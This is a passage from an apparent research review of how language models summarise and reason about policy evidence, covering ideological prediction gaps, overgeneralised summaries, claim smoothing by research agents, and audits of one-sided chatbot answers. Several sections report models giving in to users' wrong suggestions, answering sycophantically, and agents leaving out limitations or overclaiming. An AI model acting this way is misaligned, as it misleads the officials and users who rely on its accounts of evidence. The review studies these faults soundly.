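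So the prompt helped with both kinds of case, but less with the surprising ones. Averaged over all five prompts, accuracy on the direction questions was 68.2% for obvious cases and 69% for counter-intuitive ones, which means He's figures do not support the broader claim that models do badly on surprising results. The day-care fines case, at 39%, was one of the two hardest and not typical.

The wording probably explains why the models missed almost a third of the obvious questions. He asked what would have happened if the policy had *not* been introduced, so the correct answer for Tennessee's small classes is that scores would "decrease". A model that knows the classes raised scores and hastily answers "increase" is marked wrong. Working through the question in steps should catch many of these mistakes.

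When a finding is counter-intuitive, the same mistake can produce a correct answer from a wrong prediction. Suppose fines increased lateness, but a model predicts that they reduce it. Its prediction implies that lateness would have increased without fines, which is wrong. If the model also fails to reverse the direction, it answers "decrease" and is marked correct. Step-by-step reasoning removes the reversal error, so the model gives the wrong answer that its prediction implies.

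A rough calculation suggests that this could produce most of He's result. Let *k* be the chance that a model believes the correct direction and *s* the chance that it forgets to reverse it. Then

accuracy = *k*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *k*)*s*.

On the 18 direction questions that are not counter-intuitive, accuracy rose from about 73% with the plain question to 97% with step-by-step prompting. If the models' beliefs about those results were always correct, *s* fell from 0.27 to 0.03. If their beliefs on the counter-intuitive questions were correct in 86% of trials with either prompt, the formula predicts that accuracy on those questions would rise from 67% to 84%. It actually rose from 70% to 84%.

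The calculation ignores answers of "no significant change" and does not prove that forgotten reversals caused the smaller gain. But it shows that the gain could be smaller even if the models reasoned about surprising policies as well as about any others. Rephrasing the same questions to ask directly what the policy did would separate the two explanations.

He also calls intuitiveness the dominant factor, because differences between cases account for 67.1% of the variation that remains in the statistical model. But that model already includes the three categories of intuitiveness, so the figure measures how much cases differ for other reasons. Some cases are much harder than others, and the model does not identify why. The number of citations a study had received did not predict accuracy, but with only 40 studies, all prominent, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of familiarity.

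### When the answer key is disputed

The hardest case, at 38%, concerned American laws that give people a right to carry concealed handguns. According to He's answer key, which is based on a 2019 study, these laws increase violent crime. An expert committee quoted by RAND, an American research organisation, had earlier concluded that the evidence did not establish the direction or size of the effect. A model's answer of "no significant change" may reflect that conclusion, and a reader who knows only the older literature would not call the answer a failure of reasoning.

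The newer evidence favours He's answer. In Arnold Ventures' *Amid shifting legal and political landscapes a new report highlights the latest findings in gun policy research*, RAND's Rosanna Smart explains that additional studies had strengthened the link between such laws and homicide. Parker, in *Guns in Public*, also reports that most research finds more violent crime. Earlier studies of newer laws that require no permit had found no effect or mixed effects. Parker's own study of 11 states, published in July 2026, found that violent crime rose by about 7% in the first year. A good answer would explain which kind of law each result concerns, which is impossible when the answer must be one of three labels.

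One of He's questions concerns New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase, which did not reduce employment according to the answer key. In their EconCausal paper, Lee and colleagues use the minimum wage to illustrate how an effect can change direction with regulation, enforcement and market conditions. A model that has learned the New Jersey result will answer He's question correctly, but it may still use precedent selectively by offering that result as proof that a higher minimum wage will not reduce employment somewhere else.

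### Puzzles with provable answers

Probability puzzles avoid these disputes because their answers can be proved mathematically. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 counter-intuitive ones. Step-by-step reasoning helped more on the counter-intuitive problems, the opposite of what He found.

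The two results can be reconciled because models had almost no room to improve on the textbook exercises but plenty on the obvious cases in He's test. How much step-by-step reasoning helps depends heavily on how well models perform without it, so neither study supports a general rule about reasoning and intuition.

One of the puzzles produced an error closely related to over-transfer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two sheep. The host opens another door to reveal a sheep, and the contestant doubles the chance of winning the car by switching. In Avena and colleagues' version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, and the host, who cannot tell the two sheep apart, happens to reveal the other one. Staying with the first door now gives a two-in-three chance of success, but several models still recommended switching, applying the familiar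 answer to a problem that works differently.

A model's existing knowledge can also interfere with simple logic. *If Pigs Could Fly... Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals* (Kumaraguru, 2026) describes models making mistakes on valid arguments with false conclusions, such as one that concludes that pigs are birds from the premise that all animals are birds.

Avena and colleagues then added a wrong suggestion to each counter-intuitive problem, presented as the user's own opinion. Relative to its original level, accuracy fell by 11% when the suggestion was only a wrong answer, by 7% when it included a faulty argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when the faulty argument came from another model's earlier mistake. Every model lost accuracy, and reasoning step by step did not clearly protect them. This supports He's finding about the false consensus, on problems whose correct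 answers are indisputable. It also suggests a risk in the common practice of checking advice by pasting one chatbot's argument into another and asking if it is right.

### Findings that divide left and right

Many expectations about policy are political. People who favour free markets tend to expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, while people who favour government intervention tend not to. The two groups are also likely to disagree about whether a higher corporate tax rate reduces business investment. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee and colleagues looked for findings in EconCausal on which the two groups would expect different results.

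The researchers asked four models what each side would expect from every finding, without revealing the result. They kept a finding if at least three of the four models gave the two sides different expectations and the majority labels also differed, which left 1,056 contested items. The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of them. Twenty models then had to predict the result without a precedent, as in EconCausal's first task.

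Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention than when it favoured the market. The average gap was 8.5 percentage points for the 13 proprietary models and 14.2 points for the seven open ones. Qwen3 8B, the small model that copied almost every precedent in EconCausal, got 75.5% of the items right when the evidence favoured intervention and 55.3% when it favoured the market. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly more accurate when the evidence favoured the market, at 71.7% against 68.4%. The other two exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, had differences of less than one point.

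The gap was widest in healthcare and welfare, at around 20 points, and close to zero in taxation. A general preference for government would presumably produce a gap in taxation too. The newest models tested had smaller gaps than the older ones, so the average probably overstates the problem in current systems.

*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) tests which economic policies models prefer, which is a separate question from whether they predict a policy's effects correctly. A model could prefer a higher minimum wage and still correctly predict that it would reduce employment in a particular place. A mistaken prediction is harder for an official to notice than a policy preference, because it looks like a summary of research.

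### What could produce the gap

Part of the gap arises because more of the findings favour intervention than the market. In Lee and colleagues' original count of 751 items, later corrected to 878, the evidence favoured intervention in 58.1% and the market in 41.9%. The models' predictions split almost the same way, 59.2% to 40.8%.

If 58 of 100 findings favour intervention and 42 favour the market, a model that gets 16 of each wrong will be right on 72% of the findings that favour intervention (42 of 58) and 62% of those that favour the market (26 of 42). This ten-point gap appears even though the model predicts each side's result exactly as often as it occurs.

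The proprietary models look much like this imaginary one. Lee and colleagues ran six versions of the prompt and compared the share of errors that matched the interventionist expectation with the share that matched the market one. The interventionist share was larger by at most 2 percentage points for proprietary models and by 4.5 to 6.3 points for open models. On average, the proprietary models had learned what this literature usually finds and got the exceptions wrong, while the open models predicted interventionist results somewhat more often than the literature reports them.

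Lee and colleagues matched items on field and difficulty to check whether the findings that favoured the market were simply harder. The gap hardly changed. But the check does not rule out the mix of findings as an explanation, because dropping items afterwards does not change a model's predictions for the rest. The difficulty ratings also came from a single model, GPT-5 mini.

The direction of the result explains only a little of the models' greater accuracy on evidence that favours intervention. Such results may more often be increases, which models recognise best, but controlling for direction reduced the estimated advantage by only 10.7%. The odds of a correct answer were still about 50% higher when the evidence favoured intervention.

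The training text is a more likely source of the gap. Lee and colleagues compared two Qwen models before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The larger model already had a gap of 11.5 points before this training, and the gap grew to 16.4 points afterward. In the smaller model, it grew from 9.9 to 20.3 points. The further training widened the gap even though it improved overall accuracy. Two models from one developer are too few to establish that the gap generally arises this way, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish enough about their training for outsiders to run the same comparison.

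EconCausal's correct answers come from leading journals, which publish studies of only some of the policies that governments try and may be more likely to accept surprising or significant results. If interventions that work are more likely to reach these journals than interventions that fail, a model trained on the literature will overestimate how well the next one will work. EconCausal cannot reveal this error, and will partly reward it, because its answers are drawn from the same literature.

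The labels are a smaller concern. The four labelling models did not see the papers' results, but they did see the titles, some of which reveal the result. This could have influenced what a model thought each side would expect. Several of the models tested also belong to the same families as the labellers. However, two economics professors reviewed 126 items, and the labels matched their judgements in 93.6% and 98.4% of cases, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

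### Comparison with economists

Results on ideology were less consistent in a different benchmark. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 15 models 885 statements on which panels of leading economists had voted. Ten of the models agreed more often with economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favour markets, than with economists at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, who are more open to government intervention. The differences were small, and GPT-5.2 showed almost none.

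The models' written reasons leaned in the opposite direction from their verdicts. On 346 divisive statements, 14 of the 15 models gave reasons closer to an imitation of Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, than to one of John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both imitations, so this is weak evidence about how either economist would have argued. But the result suggests that a model's apparent ideology depends on whether one examines its verdict or its explanation.

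The models' mistakes were concentrated on questions where the economists disagreed. A "mistake" here means an answer that differs from the economists' most common vote, which may itself be wrong. Still, officials are most likely to want help with disputed questions, and on those a model's training text contains no settled opinion for it to repeat.

Gürdal and Torul also found that two models chose the same answer 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the most divisive third of the statements, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same one. An official who consults three chatbots will therefore hear less disagreement than one who consults three economists. If one chatbot is wrong about a policy's effect, the other two may well make the same mistake.

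## What models leave out of summaries and full recommendations

An official who asks a chatbot about class sizes gets paragraphs rather than one of four labels. A paragraph can correctly report the direction of a result but omit the place, period or people it came from. Researchers measure such omissions by comparing a model's prose with its source. They have done this most closely for summaries of single studies. They have judged complete policy recommendations by looser standards, such as a country's actual spending or the official reasons for a bill.

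### How a summary broadens a finding

Overgeneralisation means stating a finding more broadly than the study supports. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for it in 4,900 summaries by ten models, of which 4,300 summarised 200 research abstracts and 600 summarised full medical articles. Half of the abstracts came from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from journals such as *Science* and *Nature Human Behaviour*.

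Two coders marked every original and every summary as "restricted" or "generalised". A text counted as generalised if its results described a whole category of people or things instead of the ones studied, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing who or what had written them, and agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95).

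| Change | Original | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Studied group to general statement | Two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index | LLaMA 3.3 70B: dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes |
| Past to present | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats of one kind | ChatGPT-3.5: coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
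| Finding to advice | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | Claude 2: "government communicators should consider using more formal communication designs" |

The dulaglutide summary is a clear case of missing context because it omits the dose, the comparison, the duration and the null result, and adds the word "safe". The coffee summary is much less serious, since most readers would understand the summary and the original the same way, but the coding treats the two cases alike. The rates therefore measure how often a model widened the wording, which is more often than the change would mislead anyone. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the summaries with the original text and did not judge whether the evidence could support the broader claim.

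The policy equivalent would be to turn "small classes raised scores in Tennessee" into "small classes raise scores".

### Rates for medical and other research

On the 100 medical abstracts, the newer models in the study differed widely. These are the numbers of texts with a generalised conclusion.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
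| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The study's best-known finding, that the worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, is a net figure obtained by subtracting the 20 originals from the counts for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed three.

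The evidence behind Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation of Claude for summarising research is weaker than it sounds. They recommend it because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the number of generalised conclusions, from 20 to 40, and its result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064).

The medical figures may not apply to research on policy. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 already had a generalised conclusion, including 88 of the 100 from non-medical journals. With a plain request, the four older models produced between 83 and 91 generalised summaries of those 100 abstracts, about as many as the originals. The coding could not register any further broadening of conclusions that were already general. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical texts. Many policy evaluations are closer in style to behavioural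 research than to clinical trials, and a model summarising them may pass on an overgeneral claim by copying the abstract faithfully.

Authors overgeneralise without a model's help. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of papers evaluating AI generalise from particular models to AI as a whole. Papers can also state their findings more cautiously in the body than in the abstract, which is often all a model can read because of a journal's paywall. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used an open OpenAI model to rate how strongly each section of thousands of articles stated the main result. The discussion was the most cautious section in six of eight journals. The sections differed little in the humanities and social science journals, so reading only abstracts is probably a smaller hazard for education policy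 than for health policy.

The written record may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after chatbots spread. The drop could come from researchers using chatbots to write abstracts, or from a change in writing fashion. If chatbots are the cause, later models will learn from text that earlier models made less cautious.

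### Human summaries and requests for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of the 100 full medical articles with the short summaries that experts write for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised, but summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in these models' summaries as in the expert ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

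An odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common, so the frequent reading of that figure as "five times as likely" is too high. If 30% of human summaries had a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 68%, a little more than twice as many. The figure is also an average across models, whose odds ratios ranged from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek. The human writers were specialists addressing other specialists, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

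Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 overall (1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and improved. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it. A simpler explanation may be that the instruction produced longer summaries, with more sentences in which a coder could find a generalisation. Their analysis did not control for length.

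The study tried only one wording of the request, and the result barely passed the threshold for significance (p = 0.02, against 0.025). An outside commentator suggested in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that testing more prompts might have improved or clarified the results. Officials should still not assume that adding "be accurate" to a question will restore the missing conditions.

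### Changes of tone and emphasis

A summary can keep every qualification in its source and still leave a different impression. For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four small or old models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases on average, and in 34.5% for the worst combination of model and text type.

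Nearly all of these changes were to or from "neutral". Complete reversals between positive and negative never exceeded 4% for any model on either kind of text. Some of the smaller shifts may come from the classifier rather than the summaries. In one example, a customer praises a Samsung tablet's apps, speed and light weight but returns it because it has too little storage. GPT-4o mini classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative. The summary left out the speed and weight, but many readers would also call the original review negative, since the customer returned the tablet.

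To measure omissions, Alessa and colleagues divided each source into thirds and calculated how similar in meaning the summary was to each part. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was closer to the beginning than to the middle by more than a set margin. This tendency could matter for policy evaluations, which often discuss their limitations near the end. But comparing a summary with a whole third of a document is a coarse measure. California's evaluation depended on one comparison between two groups of schools, and a summary could omit that comparison with hardly any effect on the score.

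### Whether newer models still do it

No one appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's coding on the models of 2026. The closest successor, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), measures "smoothing", which means drawing a conclusion from many documents that is stronger or broader than they support. The study tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations.

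Singha Roy and colleagues first extract a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one model searches the cited documents for support, and another searches them for anything that limits or contradicts it. An LLM judge, a language model used to score other models' answers, then rates the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. They treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. These are the results for the largest of their four question sets.

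| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Human annotators were less severe than the judge. In a sample of 73 conclusions, one annotator gave a score of 3 or higher to only 62% of those the judge had scored that high. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the order of the systems was similar on all four sets, and the gap between Sol and Gemini is too large to attribute to the judge.

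Claude models were the most faithful in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o was among the least faithful. Here the OpenAI models did best. The tasks differ too much to show that either company's models have changed, but the reversal is a good reason not to choose a chatbot for policy work based on the 2025 ranking.

One cause seems to be that the systems rarely open the documents they cite. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. An excerpt that short from California's evaluation could easily include the rise in test scores and omit the finding that scores rose just as much without added exposure to small classes. Supplying the full documents, together with an instruction to match each claim to the evidence, cut the share of misleading conclusions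 by more than half.

Singha Roy and colleagues also noticed more smoothing when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, because the system dropped qualifications to justify a choice. Officials often ask such questions. But most of the paper's examples are about machine learning, and nobody has measured smoothing on a set of policy questions.

Other tests found similar problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 100 tasks in which models carried out research and wrote it up. Claude Sonnet 5 left out limitations in 70 tasks and overclaimed in 77, while Claude Opus 4.8 left out limitations in 60 and overclaimed in 86. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared models' conclusions with those of reference reviews, and the most complete model recovered about 41% of the reviews' conclusions. Overgeneralisation evidently persists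 in models released since 2025, but these studies all measure it differently, so they cannot show whether it has become more or less common.

### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

Writing a recommendation is more demanding for a model than writing a summary, because it must decide what to include without a source text. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas. The four models each produced six budgets for Spain and six for Germany, for a total of 48. The prompt gave the size of the budget and described the country's problems, such as youth unemployment in Spain and refugee integration in Germany.

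The models gave pensions about 15% of the money on average, while real European budgets give them 40% to 45%. GPT-4o gave them only 8%. Housing got about four times its real share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reproduce public debate, in which people argue about housing far more than pension contributions, but their study did not measure that debate.

Part of the gap comes from the design, because the models had to fund education, justice, the environment and other areas that the reference figures do not list, which left less for everything else. The last two columns of the table below correct for this by counting only the five areas with a reference figure. All numbers are approximate.

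| Area | Real share | Models' share | Real share of these five | Models' share of these five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 42.5% | 15.3% | 49% | 26% |
| Health | 27.5% | 18.6% | 32% | 31% |
| Family | 9% | 5.9% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 5.5% | 11.2% | 6% | 19% |
| Housing | 2% | 8.7% | 2% | 15% |

On this count, the models' shares for health and family are almost exactly right, and their share for pensions is too low by a factor of about two instead of three. There is still a large shift from pensions to employment and housing.

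A government might want to spend more on housing, so a budget that departs from the real one is not necessarily bad. But most pension spending pays for commitments to people who have already retired or contributed, so a minister cannot halve it in a year. The models' budgets do not reflect that constraint. Each allocation came with a justification of one or two sentences, and GPT-4o's were mostly just the amount an area would receive, in billions, and what the money would ensure.

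GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced nearly the same budget for both countries. That similarity alone doesn't show that they failed to use context, because the real budgets of Spain and Germany also resemble each other, and the researchers compared both with a single European pattern. The better evidence is that the two models hardly responded to the different problems in the prompt. Claude did respond, giving pensions more than health in Spain, where the prompt stressed ageing and underfunded long-term care, and health more than pensions in Germany. Even so, its German figure for pensions ranged from 15% to 26% across six identical requests, so an official could have received quite different advice by asking again.

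### Reasons for Romanian bills

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) compared models' reasons for a policy with the official ones. In Romania, an explanatory memorandum sets out the case for each bill. The researchers gave six models the contents of 15 bills and asked each model to write the memorandum five times per bill, which produced 450 texts. An LLM judge scored each text from 1 to 5 on how close it came to the official version.

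Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 each averaged about 4.6, and three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. The models did best on bills that implemented European Union directives or changed procedures, averaging 4.53. They did worst on bills with particular domestic motives, such as one that reserved funds for a specific religious institution, which scored 3.93. For these bills, the models gave plausible general reasons but missed the actual political ones. Haiku usually found the right kinds of argument but sometimes added invented article numbers or wrong dates.

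The scores probably overstate how well the models did. The judge never gave less than 3, so a score of 3.93 is low for this test. The judge also tended to favour longer texts, and the leading models wrote about twice as much as the others. The test covered 15 bills, so the contrast between easy and hard ones is based on a handful of cases.

The standard limits what the study can show about selective precedent. A memorandum argues for its bill, so a model that added a country where the same law had failed would have moved further from the official text and might have lost marks. High scores show that a model can reconstruct a government's case, but an official who wants to know whether the bill will work also needs the case against it.

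This omission is also hard for a reader to notice. The general reasons the models gave were not absurd, and someone unfamiliar with the politics of a bill would have no cause to suspect that the real motive was missing.

### Recommendations drawn from official reports

In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) collected 493 recommendations from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. They gave three models the evidence behind each recommendation and asked each to write a new one. Experts in policymaking then rated 240 recommendations from GPT-4o, the best of the three, on scales from 1 to 3.

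Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged 2.79 to 2.86 for relevance to the evidence, depending on the source of the reports, and 2.46 to 2.55 for agreement with the human-written recommendation. The experts considered about 60% of its recommendations practical enough to act on.

Edwards and colleagues interpret the lower agreement as a sign that models can offer a different perspective. It could equally mean that the model lacked details. One human recommendation is for a named local body to produce a seven-minute briefing for practitioners and set up a group to lead the work. The evidence printed beside it mentions neither the body nor the briefing, so a model could not have known who should act or how.

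The experts did not rate whether a recommendation suited its policy setting, which Edwards and colleagues leave for later work. The prompt that scored best on automatic measures included the instruction "Please do not include context or rationale at this stage," so any conditions missing from the answers were partly a result of that instruction.

Most importantly, human annotators had already chosen the evidence, extracting passages that averaged between 219 and 742 tokens (the word fragments that models process) from reports that averaged roughly 8,000 to 13,000.

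### Which precedents a model volunteers

No published study appears to have counted the successes, failures and conditions that models mention when asked whether a range of policies will work. Such a count would measure selective precedent directly. EconCausal, like most of the tests of summaries and recommendations, gave the models their source material. Singha Roy and colleagues let the systems choose their own sources, but checked the systems' conclusions only against the documents cited. A report on class sizes that cited only Tennessee's trial would get a perfect score if it described that trial accurately.

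To measure selective precedent, researchers would need to agree on a list of comparable cases before seeing any answers. For small classes, the list might contain Tennessee, Wisconsin, California and Austin. If a model mentioned Tennessee and Wisconsin in nearly every answer and the other two in hardly any, that would be selective precedent, even if it described each case accurately. The researchers would have to allow for length, because a short answer may only have room for one case, and for fame, because Tennessee's trial is much better known than Austin's schools. They could ask for exactly two cases and see how often the second was a counterexample. They would also need to repeat each question with neutral, hopeful and doubtful wording, because a model that cites California only when the user already sounds sceptical is of little help to an official who sounds neutral or hopeful.

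## Audits of chatbots and research tools

The nearest available evidence on which cases a model cites without being asked comes from audits that count the sides an answer presents instead of the cases. Several audits have asked public chatbots and research tools disputed questions and measured how often the answers were one-sided, meaning that they gave points for only one side. The rates run from 0% to 95%, and much of that range comes from how the auditors worded the questions and how long the answers could be.

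### Nine tools and 168 debate questions

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public systems as they stood on 27 August 2025: four search chatbots, which answer from a handful of web pages, and five "deep research" tools, which search repeatedly and write long reports with citations. The audit used 168 questions from ProCon, a website that sets out the arguments for and against contested proposals, so every question had material on both sides.

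A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each statement as agreeing with the view implied in the question, disagreeing with it, or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained both a statement that agreed and one that disagreed. It counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and an LLM judge gave its tone the highest of five confidence scores.

The last column below is a rough figure, the average number of statements per answer multiplied by the average share that were relevant to the question.

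| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Relevant statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 124 |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 24 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 7 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 14 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5 |

Perplexity's ordinary search chatbot gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the questions, and its tone was almost always very confident. Its deep research tool was much less confident, but 63.1% of its answers were still one-sided, so an official can learn little from a cautious tone about whether an answer covers both sides.

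Copilot's 94.8% may partly reflect how one-sided answers are defined. The formula counts an answer made up only of neutral statements as one-sided, because it has no point for either side. Copilot's answers had few relevant statements and were never overconfident, as one would expect if many were vague. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues do not report how many answers took no side.

Short answers are also more likely to be one-sided by chance. Suppose each relevant statement has an independent one-in-ten chance of supporting the other side. An answer with *n* relevant statements has a 0.9ⁿ chance of containing no such statement, which is 59% for five statements, 23% for 14 and practically zero for 124. Brevity could therefore explain a good part of the results for Copilot and Gemini. It can't explain the result for GPT-5 deep research, which omitted the other side more than half the time despite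 writing over 100 relevant statements per answer. That figure may be too low, since one mislabelled statement in 124 is enough to make a one-sided answer count as two-sided. The researchers checked the judge against human annotators on confidence and on whether sources supported a statement, but they report no check of the labels that determine one-sidedness.

GPT-5 deep research also had the best sourcing of the tools in the table. Its listed sources failed to support 12.5% of its relevant statements, compared with 97.5% for Perplexity's deep research tool. An official who checked GPT-5's citations would find most of them sound but would learn nothing about the side of the debate that the tool left out.

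### Questions that ask for one side

The example printed in the paper comes close to selective precedent. The researchers asked GPT-5 deep research why we should ban bottled water and, separately, why we should not. Each answer mostly argued the side the question asked for. The answer against a ban cited a university where plastic bottle waste rose by 8.5% after a ban because students bought other drinks instead. That precedent is relevant, but an official would also need to know what happened at other universities with similar bans.

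Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. The term seems too harsh for replies to some of their questions. "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" is a request for reasons on one side, and a human expert might well give them without comment. A one-sided reply doesn't mislead someone who wants one side of a debate, but it does mislead an official who hasn't noticed the assumption in the question and reads the reply as an assessment of the evidence.

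The measure is also yes or no, so a single sentence can change the result. An answer that described Tennessee's gains from small classes and added that small classes are expensive would count as two-sided, even if it never mentioned California. The measure also rewards false balance, presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. *DeepTRACE* doesn't assess whether an answer is right. OpenAI and Google have replaced the models behind their products since August 2025, so the table is poor evidence about the tools an official would use now.

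### What a research tool reads first

Later audits have not settled how current products would perform. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in a study covered by Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). It found that 90% of answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". That figure combines three faults, so the share of one-sided answers could be as high as 90% or much lower. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, which is a separate problem from one-sidedness.

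In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier stage, the choice of documents to read. They suspected that an early document in favour of a claim leads a tool to search for more of the same and to stop before finding any counterevidence. For each of 36 disputed claims, they tested this by giving a freely available research agent the same fixed pool of documents under two conditions. The search results listed supporting documents first in one condition and opposing documents first in the other.

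Each document had a score from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of runs, the documents it had read pointed in a different direction (for, against or neutral) from the pool as a whole. Two documents is a very small sample, so the ranking would strongly affect what any reader who stopped there had seen. But the early reading also affected the agent's later searches. Both versions of each run began with the same query, and by the fourth search the queries differed in 63.9% of the pairs.

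In a test on 200 medical questions, where two open models each made four searches, the order of the documents changed the average by 0.24. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites another test, DeepHalluBench, in which research agents favoured evidence they saw early or repeatedly. If a search for class-size research lists five pages on Tennessee before the first on California, an agent may never reach the California research.

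Xiao and colleagues tested no commercial product and did not grade the final reports. Their experiment shows that one-sidedness can arise before a model writes a word, in a tool that would summarise both sides fairly if it read them. (They also propose a statistical correction for unrepresentative reading, one of several ways to detect the problem.)

### The Washington Post test and its replication

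In June 2026 *The Washington Post* asked six models 30 political questions and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%.

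A published replication found that most of the effect for GPT-5.5 and Claude depended on the *Post*'s instructions and choice of questions. The *Post* had used a system prompt (instructions that a model receives before the user's question) that limited answers to 30 words, asked for a ninth-grade reading level and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The replication produced similar results with the same prompt, then tested versions with parts removed. These are the shares of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

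| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0.0% |

The replicator got 38.0% for Claude with the *Post*'s full prompt, so a few points of difference between the two tests are unrelated to the instructions.

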